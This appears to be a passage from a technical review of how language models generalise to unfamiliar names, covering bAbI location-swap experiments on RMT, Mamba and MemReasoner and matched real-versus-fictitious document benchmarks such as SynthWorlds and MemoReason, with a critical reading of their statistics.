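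Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in early layers convert words to roles, those in middle layers predict the next role, and those in late layers find the word that has that role. Switching off the most important heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to near zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all the model's heads were off.

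The separation was incomplete, because the activity that represented roles still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain content effects like those Lampinen and colleagues found. The guess is reasonable, but they did not test it on realistic arguments.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same two patterns to find out what produces such roles. They swapped the average activity for role A with that for role B and counted how often the network gave the other pattern's answer. This never happened with a vocabulary of 50 words, happened in 5% of tests with 100 words, and happened nearly always with 500 or more. With 100 words but ten patterns instead of two, it happened 95% of the time. The networks with small vocabularies had still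 learned to complete new sequences correctly, and they also developed roles if trained long enough.

In another experiment, some words appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B, and the test swapped these roles. When every word had a fixed role in training, networks failed with 100 words but succeeded with much larger vocabularies, which fits the theorem's emphasis on varied symbols.

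More surprisingly, an MLP did as well as a transformer. With 10,000 words, swapping the roles changed its answer every time, and it handled reversed roles perfectly. This does not contradict the proof that MLPs fail on AA and AB. The proof assumes separate weights for each position, but Li and Webb's MLP used one table of word vectors for all positions. They also drew their test words from the training vocabulary, and each word would have appeared about 2,000 times in training. The MLP had learned to use familiar words in new roles, but the experiment did not test it on unseen words.

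## Replacing the locations in bAbI stories, 2024 to 2026

Researchers at IBM and Princeton tested whether language models fine-tuned on bAbI could answer with places that never appear in the fine-tuning stories. Ko, Dai and colleagues presented the first version of the test in *MemReasoner*, a 2024 workshop paper. Das and colleagues described it more fully in 2025, and several of the same researchers returned to it in 2026. Unlike the early memory networks, these models could read and write words such as "cafe", so a failure could not be due to a word missing from their output vocabulary.

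The researchers replaced all six bAbI locations in the test stories and expected answers. The office became a library, the garden a garage, the kitchen a cafe, the bathroom an attic, the bedroom a basement and the hallway a gym. They used task 1, where one sentence gives a person's location, and task 2, which has two-hop questions like the one about Mary's football. They fine-tuned a separate model for each task.

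### High scores on very long texts

The test was partly a response to results on BABILong, a set of long texts introduced by Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024). Each text scatters the sentences of a bAbI story among sentences from books, which can stretch the story to millions of tokens. Small networks fine-tuned on these texts did far better than the general models of the time. One network with 137 million parameters was trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens and kept high accuracy on single-fact questions in texts of 10 million tokens.

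Kuratov and colleagues point out that the stories in their data use so few names and objects that a fine-tuned model can quickly learn which words distinguish a bAbI fact from a line in a book. They partly countered this by including irrelevant facts with the same vocabulary. But a model could still score highly using a method that works only for six particular rooms, and the new locations test for this.

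### How the three networks store a story

Das and colleagues compared three designs, including the Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT), the design behind the 10-million-token result. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) describes a model that reads a long text in segments, with a few extra memory tokens at the start and end of each. The network's output at the end tokens becomes the starting memory for the next segment. If Mary takes the football in one segment and goes to the cafe in the next, the memory tokens have to carry the information that she has the football.

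Mamba processes text one token at a time and updates a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that summarises the text so far. How much a token changes the state depends on the token and its context, so Mamba can learn to retain "football" and ignore filler. The fixed size makes Mamba fast on long texts but can make its recall of details unreliable.

MemReasoner, the researchers' own design, stores each sentence as a separate vector. It answers the football question in five steps:

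1. An encoder turns every sentence, and the question, into a vector.
2. A small recurrent network adds information about the order of the sentences.
3. The model writes these ordered vectors to its memory and reads from it with the question. The result, called the readout, is the closest match to the question that the memory can produce.
4. The model adds the readout to the question and reads again.
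5. It finds the sentence closest to the last readout and gives that sentence's original vector to a decoder, which completes "The football is in the".

The fourth step, the query update, works like the extra hop in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' memory network, but with a chosen weight α:

z_q ← z_q + αz_r

Here z_q is the question's vector and z_r is the readout. Order matters because Mary may have visited several places. The decoder doesn't need the order information, and the researchers left it out because the decoder might learn to rely on it.

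### Training on the supporting facts

MemReasoner can learn from the final answers alone, or also from marked supporting facts, as the memory network of 2014 did. Das and colleagues call this supporting-fact supervision. For each hop, they add a penalty that depends on how far the readout is from the right sentence:

v = softmax(−d₁, −d₂, …)

penalty = −ln v_s

Here dᵢ is the distance from the readout to sentence i, and s is the index of the correct sentence. If three sentences are at distances 1, 2 and 3, the values of v are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The penalty is 0.41 if the nearest sentence is correct and 2.41 if the furthest is, so training moves the readout towards the correct sentence.

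RMT and Mamba do not select sentences, so the researchers could not easily use this penalty. Instead, they trained both models to write out the supporting facts in response to a separate prompt. This teaches a model to produce "Mary went to the kitchen" but doesn't directly make it use that sentence to answer the question.

### Scores with the old and new locations

The table gives each model's accuracy on the original and changed stories, and the share of its original accuracy that it kept. *ImReasoner* (Ko, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports the original scores for the supervised versions of RMT and Mamba. The other scores come from the 2025 paper.

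| Model | Task 1, original | Task 1, new places | Kept | Task 2, original | Task 2, new places | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMT | 97.7% | 44.7% | 46% | 97.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| RMT, all facts marked | 100% | 31.3% | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mamba | 100% | 74.4% | 74% | 95% | 34.5% | 36% |
| Mamba, all facts marked | 100% | 52.7% | 53% | 93% | 45.2% | 49% |
| MemReasoner | 100% | 98.6% | 99% | 39.5% | 20.7% | 52% |
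| MemReasoner, 1% of stories marked | – | – | – | 74.4% | 49.6% | 67% |
| MemReasoner, all facts marked | – | – | – | 99.6% | 63.9% | 64% |

The share of accuracy a model keeps when the locations change can overstate a weak model's ability. Guessing at random among the six new locations would score about 17%, so MemReasoner's 20.7% on task 2 without supervision is little evidence of a skill that carries over to new names.

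MemReasoner lost almost no accuracy on task 1. Its decoder receives the vector of a single sentence, such as "Mary went to the cafe", and only has to recover the last word. The model also kept producing words outside the bAbI vocabulary throughout fine-tuning, because half of each batch was Wikipedia text that it had to reconstruct from vectors. Das and colleagues mention no such text for RMT or Mamba.

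The Wikipedia text cannot be the whole explanation. Larimar, the model MemReasoner is built on, was fine-tuned on the same mixture but lacks the order information and the repeated reading. It scored 24.9% on task 1 with new places, down from 63% with the old ones. The comparison doesn't show how well MemReasoner would have done without the Wikipedia text, or how well RMT and Mamba would have done with it.

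Supervision raised MemReasoner's accuracy on task 2 by about 60 points with the old places and 43 with the new ones. But even with every supporting fact marked, its accuracy was more than a third lower with the new places than with the old ones, so supervision evidently did not remove its dependence on familiar names.

Supervision lowered the task 1 scores with new places by 13 points for RMT and 22 points for Mamba. This may be because writing out the supporting facts gave the models more practice in producing the six old names. That would not explain why supervision raised Mamba's score on task 2 by 11 points.

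Das and colleagues also tested an RMT model fine-tuned on long BABILong texts. With the new places it scored 12.4% on task 1 and 1.6% on task 2, even though these stories contained no book text. Models of this kind average 99% on the first five tasks without book text when the places are familiar. So training on very long texts had not made RMT less dependent on the six locations. (This model was also much smaller than the RMT in the table, with 0.14 billion parameters instead of 0.77 billion.)

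### How stable the numbers are

The 2025 paper gives two values for one important score. Its text gives MemReasoner with 1% supervision a score of 64.9% on task 2 with new places, but its table gives 49.6%. The table lists 63.9% for full supervision, so the text probably reports that score by mistake, with a typing error.

The difference matters because the text compares that score with the 45.2% of fully supervised Mamba. The table's figure gives an advantage of 4.4 points, not the 20 points that would be impressive with a hundredth of the supervision. Sampling alone gives each score, measured on 1,000 stories, a standard error of about 1.6 points.

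The scores also differ between papers. In an appendix, Ko and colleagues reprint some results from the 2024 version of the test:

| Model | Task 1, 2024 | Task 1, 2025 | Task 2, 2024 | Task 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMT | 45.8% | 44.7% | 23.7% | 0.6% |
| Mamba | 67% | 74.4% | 44% | 34.5% |
| MemReasoner, all facts marked | 87.2% | – | 52.7% | 63.9% |

RMT's fall to 0.6% was the most dramatic result of the 2025 test, but it had fallen much less in the test a year earlier. Ko and colleagues warn that the scores may not be fully comparable because generating the dataset involves randomness. However, replacing six words with fixed substitutes in a standard test set involves no randomness, so a difference in training seems a more likely cause. Kuratov and colleagues had already found that RMT's accuracy varied between runs on texts longer than those it was trained on.

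How long a model trains has a large effect too. Das and colleagues tracked a heavily supervised version of MemReasoner on task 2:

| Passes through the training data | Original places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 99% | 78.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 47.3% |
| 200 | 100% | 52.7% |

Between 66 and 100 training passes, MemReasoner's score with new places fell by 31 points while its original score barely moved. The extra training seems to have tied the model more closely to the six old places, and a researcher who ran only the original test would not have noticed. The stopping point changed MemReasoner's score by more than the gap between some of the models, and the models trained for different lengths of time, with Mamba stopping after 20 passes and MemReasoner after 200.

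These results therefore do not reliably rank the designs on task 2, but they do show that every model in both versions of the test lost a large part of its accuracy on that task when the places changed.

### Collapsed vectors and staged training

Without supervision, MemReasoner answered only 39.5% of the original task 2 questions correctly. Ko and colleagues attribute this to representation collapse, in which a network gives different sentences nearly the same vector. If "Mary went to the cafe" and "John went to the gym" are almost identical in memory, the model can't reliably select the right sentence, and the decoder can't distinguish the two places.

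They measured how similar the stored vectors were and found an average variance between sentences of 0.044 and an average cosine similarity of 0.59, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They suggest that training on the final answer alone allows this similarity, because a model can reduce its errors through shortcuts or memorisation without keeping the sentences distinct.

To remedy this, they train the model in stages. For the first 50 passes through the data, the model learns only to reconstruct text from its vectors, which it cannot do if different sentences have the same vector. After that, it also learns from the answers. The average variance rose to 0.097 and the cosine similarity fell to 0.39. They call the improved model ImReasoner.

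| Model, without marked facts | Task 2, original | Task 2, new places | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemReasoner | 39.5% | 20.7% | 52% |
| ImReasoner | 90% | 30.4% | 34% |

With staged training, ImReasoner scored 50 points higher with the old places but only 10 points higher with the new ones, still below Mamba's score in either version of the test. The training thus seems to have solved most of the original problem but little of the problem with names. The bAbI sentences ImReasoner learned to reconstruct contained only the old places, so it may have learned to distinguish "kitchen" from "bathroom" but not "cafe" from "attic". Ko and colleagues could test this by measuring how similar the vectors are for sentences with new places, but they do not report that measurement.

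The 2026 paper's other scores with new places do not independently confirm the 2025 results, because the models are probably the same ones under a new name. ImReasoner's 98.6% on task 1 and its 63.9% on task 2 with full supervision exactly match the figures Das and colleagues gave for MemReasoner. Nine scores on longer versions of task 1 are also the same in both papers. All the results in the 2026 paper come from a single run.

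### Changes that leave the six places alone

BABILong-soft, another test from the 2025 paper, keeps the old names and makes the irrelevant text harder to ignore. Instead of lines from books, it adds sentences such as "Daniel journeyed to the garden", which use the same people, verbs and places as the story. Once the story has settled the answer, the added sentences never mention the person whose location matters, so the correct answer stays the same.

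The RMT model trained on BABILong scored 59% on task 1 with 1,000 tokens of this text and 21% with 4,000, although it could handle far longer texts padded with book lines. This fits Kuratov and colleagues' concern that a model might learn to spot facts by their vocabulary, which doesn't help when every sentence has that vocabulary. But the low scores could also be because BABILong-soft has many more movements to track than the training texts. ImReasoner stayed near 100% on task 1, but its accuracy on task 2 fell sharply beyond 1,000 tokens.

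Das and colleagues also gave models trained on two-hop questions some one-hop questions about the same six places. Here RMT scored 100% and Mamba 86%. MemReasoner scored only 45%, or 56% with full supervision, perhaps because the two readings it had learned to make were one too many. The design that coped best with new names on task 1 did worst on an easier question with familiar names, so neither test can serve as a general measure of reasoning. (RMT's advantage vanished with book text. With 1,000 tokens it scored 19%, and supervised MemReasoner 44%.)

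### Whether the models had memorised their answers

RMT must have used the stories to score 97.5% with the original locations. The bAbI program can leave the football in any of the six rooms, so a model that recalled a fixed link between footballs and kitchens would be right about one time in six. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that RMT had memorised its answers, but its fall to 0.6% with the new locations could still mean that it had learned a method that works only with the original six.

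The names of the new places had appeared in pretraining, so the failure has a different cause from the one in the theory of copying, which concerns untrained tokens. The problem probably arose in fine-tuning, when every correct answer was one of six words. As with the early memory networks, such training can teach a model to avoid words that are never the answer. The model could correctly track Mary to the cafe and still score "cafe" too low to output it.

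RMT's result on task 2 fits this explanation. If it had failed to track the football but could still output the new place names, guessing among them would have given about 170 correct answers out of 1,000. It gave about six, so most of its answers were probably not new places, unless it systematically chose the wrong one.

A test by RMT's developers also suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from changing the answer word. In *Mastering Long-Context Multi-Task Reasoning With Transformers and Recurrent Memory*, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2025) changed the names of people, objects and places in BABILong texts but kept the answer words. An RMT model trained jointly on ten tasks lost almost no accuracy at any length up to 32,000 tokens when the question came only at the end. In sys-bAbI, too, exchanging people's names left the answers to location questions unchanged, and it lowered accuracy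 less than the new places did here.

This comparison is limited because RMT models trained on one task, like those in the IBM and Princeton test, were less robust than the one trained on ten. It is also unclear which questions Bulatov and colleagues used, because they name tasks 1 to 5 in their text but tasks 11 to 15 in their chart's caption.

Replacing each place with the same word every time makes the cause of a lower score harder to find. All six places change together, and the papers give no separate scores for each. If a model never produced the word "gym", for example, that alone could make a sixth of its answers wrong.

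Changing one place at a time would be more informative. If only the kitchen became a cafe, questions whose answer is still "office" would show whether an unfamiliar place elsewhere in the story disrupts the reasoning, while questions whose answer is "cafe" would also require the model to produce the new word. Drawing the replacements at random from a long list would show whether the result depends on these six.

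### Counting the wrong answers

The researchers could learn more from the existing stories by sorting the wrong answers, as Longpre and colleagues did. An answer that names the wrong replacement location, such as "garage" instead of "cafe", suggests that the model followed the wrong fact, but an answer that names an original location is harder to interpret.

Counting how often a model repeats the answer to the original story would miss many cases, because the model has no information about which old place each new one replaced. It might answer "kitchen" for "cafe" because the two are similar, but an attic is at least as similar to a bedroom as to the bathroom it replaced. A model that located the football in the attic but could only name old places might well answer "bedroom", when the original answer was "bathroom".

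A better count would list the old places that a model names separately for each correct answer. Here are invented results for two models that never produce a new place, with 100 stories in each row:

| Model | Correct answer | Answered "kitchen" | Answered "bedroom" | Answered another old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cafe | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| A | attic | 3 | 88 | 9 |
| B | cafe | 17 | 16 | 67 |
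| B | attic | 16 | 18 | 66 |

Both models have an accuracy of zero. Model A's answers depend strongly on where the football is, so it identifies the right place but does not output its name. Model B gives much the same mix of answers wherever the football is, so it either does not track the football or does not distinguish the new places. Model A might need only a few training examples with other answers, while model B would need to learn to track locations in stories that use the new names.

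Researchers could check MemReasoner's reasoning directly by recording which sentence it selects at each hop. Ko and colleagues did something similar by hand for a few of ImReasoner's mistakes on BABILong. In one case, ImReasoner correctly found "Daniel discarded the milk" but then chose "Daniel got the milk there" instead of the sentence that gave Daniel's location. They do not report such a check for the stories with new places.

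Testers would also have to save the models' full replies. According to *Voltic* (2026), the official BABILong scorer checks whether the correct answer appears before the first full stop in a reply, so the score does not show which wrong place a model named.

### General models

Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 one includes results for a general-purpose model on the changed stories. The closest figures, which Das and colleagues quote from earlier work, are for GPT-3 on the original stories. With step-by-step prompting, it scored 97.3% on task 1 and 72.2% on task 2.

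*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that even leading models still make mistakes on the three-fact task in BABILong, a long version of bAbI. Those mistakes occur with the six familiar places, so they are not evidence that models have trouble with new names.

Testing a current model on the changed stories without fine-tuning would measure something different from the IBM and Princeton test, because such a model has not been trained on thousands of examples whose answers all came from the same six words. It may have seen bAbI in pretraining, since the stories have been public since 2015, and a lower score with new places could reveal that. To find out whether narrow training still ties a skill to a few names, researchers would have to fine-tune a current model on the six old places and then test it with new ones.

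## Matched real and fictitious documents, from 2024

Few people outside its developer can check which names a general language model met in pretraining. Researchers therefore compare its accuracy on texts about real people, places and companies with its accuracy on texts about invented ones:

familiarity gap = accuracy with real entities − accuracy with invented entities

The gap between scores on real and fictitious documents is informative only if the two sets are otherwise equally hard. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions about France and 70% on questions about an invented country. The model may have relied on facts about France from its training, but the article about the invented country may also be longer or more clumsily written, or its questions may need more reasoning steps.

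### Two sets of questions that did not match

For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) made fictitious versions of 300 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 replaced names and other key words, and the researchers had each passage translated into Chinese and back to change its wording. A language model then wrote two-, three- and four-hop questions about each passage, 900 in total, and people checked them. For comparison, the researchers took 900 existing questions about real Wikipedia passages from three datasets.

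GPT-4's F1 scores on the real datasets were 82.3 (HotpotQA), 67.4 (2WikiMultihopQA) and 65.4 (MuSiQue). On the invented questions, it scored 62.8 with two hops, 56.4 with three and 53.5 with four.

The main objection, which *MemoReason* raises, is that the two sets contain different questions, and this alone could explain the gap. GPT-4's scores support this. They differ by 19.5 points between HotpotQA and the invented two-hop questions, but they also differ by 17 points between HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which are both about real subjects.

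Wu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison on another 300 passages, all from HotpotQA. GPT-4 scored 78.6 on the originals, 70.5 after names and key words were replaced, and 67.3 after the translation step. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 86.9, 78.4 and 74.7. The translation step introduced no new names but still lowered scores by three to four points, so clumsier or less familiar wording can produce part of a gap. The altered passages apparently had new questions too, so even this comparison changed more than the names.

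They also asked about each step of the two-hop questions separately. GPT-4 answered both steps and the final question correctly in 36.3% of cases, and got the final answer right after missing at least one step in another 8.0%. For GPT-3.5, these figures were 13.3% and 17.7%. So even when the facts are invented, a model can reach the right answer without getting every step right.

### Invented news with no real version

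In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 15 series of ten news events, along with articles and questions about them. To reduce the risk that GPT-4o would retell real events under new names, they had it write several incompatible continuations at each stage, and their software picked one at random.

The events in NeoQA have no real counterparts, so the dataset cannot measure a familiarity gap. If a model fails, the question may just be hard. The dataset is more useful for testing whether a model notices that evidence is missing.

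One question asks what the author of an investigative piece doubted about a certification programme. One article names the author, Selvia Renek, and another reports Renek's doubts. Qwen2.5-32B, the best overall of seven small open models, answered 79.4% of such questions correctly when all the articles were available. When an essential article was missing, it chose "unanswerable" only 41.7% of the time.

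Models did worst when the missing article was the one that identified the author. In 70% to 91% of their errors there, they gave the answer that the full evidence would have supported. They could find that answer by matching "certification programme" in the question to the same words in the remaining article, a shortcut that works whatever the author's name is.

GPT-4 Turbo also did surprisingly well without any articles. It answered 53.6% of a sample of two-hop questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. On questions about lengths of time it scored 24.4%. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious giveaways and suspect that a similar model can predict what GPT-4o invents. If so, a model can guess some answers even when invented names keep it from recalling facts.

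### The same facts in two worlds

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) wrote matching real and invented versions of more than 6,000 documents for *SynthWorlds*. They began with 161,000 facts from Wikidata and renamed the entities consistently, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They shifted every date by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them.

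A language model first wrote each document with the invented names and then replaced them with the real ones. If it had started with the real names, it could have added facts from memory, such as a detail about Vienna in an article on Austria. The researchers also discarded any invented document whose real subject a model could guess.

The table gives F1 scores on 1,200 questions that each combine facts from two to four documents.

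| What the model received | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | GPT-OSS-120B, real | GPT-OSS-120B, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 43.5 | 22.1 |
| Results of repeated searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 23.6 |
| The right documents among irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | 73.6 | 82.8 |

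The scores near zero in the first row confirm that the models could not answer the invented questions from memory. The familiarity gap in the last row is negative because all four models in this test scored higher with invented names, by 2.0 to 10.3 points, when they had the right documents. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real entities distracted the models. The scoring may also have contributed, because F1 penalises a correct answer in a different form, such as "USA" for "United States", and an invented country has only one name.

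The gaps in the middle rows therefore come largely from the search. For GPT-5-mini, a single search found 56% of the necessary documents about real entities but 45% of those about invented ones.

In a second task, a model had to get from one document to another by following links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached its target 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. When it could also see the text of each page, it scored 52.3% and 30.6%. Its written reasoning explains the difference. In almost half of its steps with real names and only links, it mentioned something that hadn't appeared on any of the pages. One model on its way to Brussels chose a link to Ghent because Ghent is in Belgium. A person would also navigate better in a familiar country, so the gap measures the value of background knowledge rather than poor reasoning.

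### One hundred documents in eleven versions

*MemoReason* applies the template method of GSM-Symbolic to whole documents. Its 100 templates are mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo program, that almost certainly appear in models' training data. Each template has 12 questions and ten invented versions, giving 1,200 questions about real subjects and 12,000 about invented ones.

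Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, marked the entities and proposed rules for replacing them. Fifteen people then checked the drafts, which took about 200 hours, and had to intervene in almost half of the questions and answers. The rules keep each invented version consistent:

- If the number of dead and the number of injured add up to a total, the new numbers must also add up.
- Events stay in the same order, and years that the text calls consecutive remain consecutive.
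- A year must fall in the century that the text gives for it.
- A phrase such as "selected players" needs a number of at least two.

A solver picks new numbers and dates that satisfy the rules, usually within a limited range of the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 invented the new names, and the researchers checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure the names did not already exist.

One printed example is evidently a renamed history of France:

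| | Real version | Invented version |
|---|---|---|
| Country and year of liberation | France, 1944 | Velanthor, 1938 |
| New government and year of founding | Fifth Republic, 1958 | Sovereign Pact Stability Council, 1949 |
| Founder | Charles de Gaulle | Tarvien Molquesp |
| Years between the two events | 14 | 11 |

The number of years is a variant answer, meaning it changes with the entities. An invariant answer stays the same in every version. For example, the answer to whether the liberation came first would be "yes" for both countries. A refusal question asks for something the document does not state, so the right response is "Cannot be determined". Each document has four questions of each kind. One of the four asks for a stated fact, and the others require arithmetic, reasoning about time, or another inference.

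### Where the models lost accuracy

The researchers tested nine models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions that require reasoning. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If an interval excludes zero, chance is unlikely to explain the change.

| Model | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 (−12.4 to −3.8) | −3.2 (−7.7 to +1.4) |
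| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 (−12.6 to −2.9) | −6.0 (−10.1 to −2.1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 (−10.2 to −3.8) | −3.3 (−6.5 to −0.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 (−11.3 to −4.7) | +0.4 (−2.6 to +3.3) |
| Gemma-4-26B | −6.5 (−10.2 to −2.9) | −0.5 (−3.7 to +2.7) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6 (−10.1 to −3.1) | −1.6 (−4.6 to +1.3) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.5 (−9.9 to −3.2) | −4.2 (−7.5 to −1.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.6 (−10.4 to −2.8) | +1.5 |
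| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 (−10.8 to −5.0) | −1.7 (−4.5 to +1.0) |

All nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points when the answer changed. When it stayed the same, only three had a statistically significant drop. The effects on refusal questions were small and mixed.

Models also scored 1.9 to 9.3 points lower on questions that only required finding a stated fact when that fact had been changed, and the drop was significant for six models. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on these questions, almost as much as it lost on reasoning questions. Much of the loss may therefore come from difficulty finding or writing an unfamiliar name, and less from difficulty reasoning about it. Losses were smaller when the answer was unchanged, which fits this explanation, but those are different questions and could be easier to guess.

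Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model. Across all the questions, it scored 95.67% on the real versions and 92.30% on the invented ones. In terms of errors, the change looks much bigger:

(100 − 92.30) / (100 − 95.67) = 7.70 / 4.33 = 1.78

Claude made 78% more errors on fictitious documents than on real ones. This relative increase tends to be largest for the best models because they make few errors on real documents. OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 5.3 points overall, more than Claude did, but its errors rose by only 28%.

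### Few errors repeat the original answer

A model that relies on memorized facts about France rather than the text about Velanthor would answer 14 instead of 11. The shortcut rate, which is meant to measure how often this happens, is the share of wrong answers on the invented version that repeat the answer to the original. On this question, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, which is wrong for both countries and so does not count as a repeat.

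*MemoReason* reports shortcut rates of 1.0% to 3.2% for reasoning questions, but the true share of errors that are shortcuts could be higher. According to an appendix, the researchers calculated a rate for each question, counted questions without errors as zero, and took the average. The main results seem to use the same method, since one rate of 1.0% comes from only 41 wrong answers, where a single match would be 2.4%.

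An upper limit can still be calculated for the share of wrong answers that repeated the original answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions, equivalent to six questions on which every error repeated the original answer. With ten versions of each question, at most about 60 of its 325 wrong answers (19%) repeated the original, and the number could be as low as six. The limit is lower for the other eight models. Recall of the complete original answer is therefore not the main cause of the errors.

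The rate could have been low because the unfamiliar names didn't prompt the models to recall memorized information. To check this, the researchers kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The shortcut rates of the four models tested remained between 2.0% and 3.2%.

A model could still recall part of an answer. If it recalled that France was liberated in 1944 but took 1949 from the text, it would answer 5, and the shortcut rate would not count this as recall.

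### Changing only some of the entities

The researchers also separated names from numbers for three models, using only questions whose answers stay the same.

| Model | New numbers and dates | New names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −0.6 (−3.3 to +2.1) | −3.8 (−6.7 to −0.8) | −4.6 (−7.7 to −1.5) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −0.8 (−4.1 to +2.7) | −1.3 (−4.9 to +2.4) | −2.8 (−6.3 to +0.7) |
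| Qwen3.5-35B | −4.5 (−6.6 to −2.4) | −1.7 (−4.0 to +0.5) | −4.0 (−6.7 to −1.3) |

The clearest difference came from new names for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and from new numbers for Qwen3.5-35B. Unfamiliar names cannot explain the Qwen result, because the documents with new numbers kept the real names. The drop in performance looks more like the effect of a knowledge conflict, since a text about France with changed dates contradicts what the model learned in training.

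Replacing a random share of the entities also creates conflicts, because real names then appear beside invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 91.88% when 80% of the entities were replaced, then rose to 92.30% when all of them were. Five of the other six models showed a similar recovery, of up to 0.9 points, and the sixth barely changed. These recoveries may be too small to be real, and most of Claude's loss remained when there were no real entities left to cause a conflict.

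### Reasoning longer, and the frequency of names

OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct does not. On reasoning questions, the Think version was 15.0 points more accurate with real entities and 12.6 points more accurate with invented ones. Even with reasoning, accuracy still differed between real and invented entities.

More effort did not close it either. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons:

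| Effort | Real | Invented | Familiarity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 (1.4 to 4.8) |
| Medium | 94.3% | 89.9% | 4.4 (2.9 to 5.9) |
| High | 92.7% | 88.3% | 4.4 (2.8 to 6.0) |

The differences between the three gaps are not statistically significant. High effort lowered accuracy on both versions compared with medium effort, so the extra reasoning was not used only to handle unfamiliar names.

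If the gap comes from repeated exposure to names in training, it should be largest for documents whose names appear most often in the training data. The researchers tested this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, for which they could count names there. The correlation between name frequency and the gap was −0.10 (−0.25 to +0.03), so there was no sign of the expected positive relationship.

This is a weak test, however, because all the documents are about well-known subjects, so even the rarest names may have been common enough for the model to learn. The researchers also averaged the raw counts in each document, which lets one very common name, such as "United States", outweigh dozens of others.

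### What else could explain the gap

Gu and colleagues provide the most important evidence against a general weakness with invented entities. GPT-OSS-120B scored 9.2 points higher with invented names when it had the right SynthWorlds documents, but 3.4 points lower across the *MemoReason* questions. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same reversal. Several differences between the two tests could each contribute to this.

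Familiar wording is one possible cause. The real documents in *MemoReason* are mostly well-known Wikipedia text, which the models may have seen word for word many times. A language model wrote both versions of the SynthWorlds documents in 2025, so neither was available before then. The *MemoReason* gap may reflect familiarity with whole passages as well as with names. Researchers could test for this effect by rewording the real articles without changing any entities and checking whether accuracy falls.

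The style of the names also differs. "Caleb Ardent" and "Metrovale" combine familiar parts, while the instructions for *MemoReason* forbade ordinary first names, surnames and town endings such as "-ton" and "-ford". Names like "Tarvien Molquesp" probably split into more word pieces, which can make them harder for a model to read and copy. Testing models on invented names with the same number of pieces as the originals would show how much this matters.

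Some of the invented text is implausible even when it follows every rule. The document about Velanthor describes the Sovereign Pact Stability Council as "a semi-presidential system", which makes sense for a republic but not for a council. A reader who is confused by that sentence is not necessarily reasoning badly.

A new name can also remove information that a question needs. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about solar eclipses in which software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered labels. Both the right and wrong options then became partly plausible, and the model chose a wrong one. The *MemoReason* questions are meant to be answerable from the document alone, but some inferences may be easier for a model that knows the real subject. For most models, scores fell most on inference questions with changed answers,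 by 7.4 to 15.7 points.

Faulty questions could also explain some of the gap, especially for the best models. Claude's overall gap is 3.4 points, so if about 3% of the invented versions were inconsistent or had a wrong expected answer, they could account for nearly all of it. The researchers' checks make that many mistakes unlikely. One audit found problems in about 1.4% of the questions, and the researchers corrected them. Testing human readers on both versions would measure how much harder the invented ones are for someone who can't rely on memorized training data.

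### Matched tests on newer models

Few matched tests include models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6. *STAGE* (2026) compares answers to 5,010 questions about 151 film screenplays before and after the names were changed. For GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, the estimated effects of new names were negative, but every confidence interval included zero. The effect was weak and uncertain both when the models received relevant scenes and when they received only the question. Only the names changed, so these results do not rule out a larger effect from changing numbers and dates as well.

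Kang and colleagues found clearer losses when they renamed the characters of a Chinese television drama. They averaged the results over two sets of new names, which makes it less likely that one unlucky choice of names caused the drop. Since the models answered without step-by-step thinking, the result may not apply to models that reason first.

Neither study includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the size of the familiarity gap in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.
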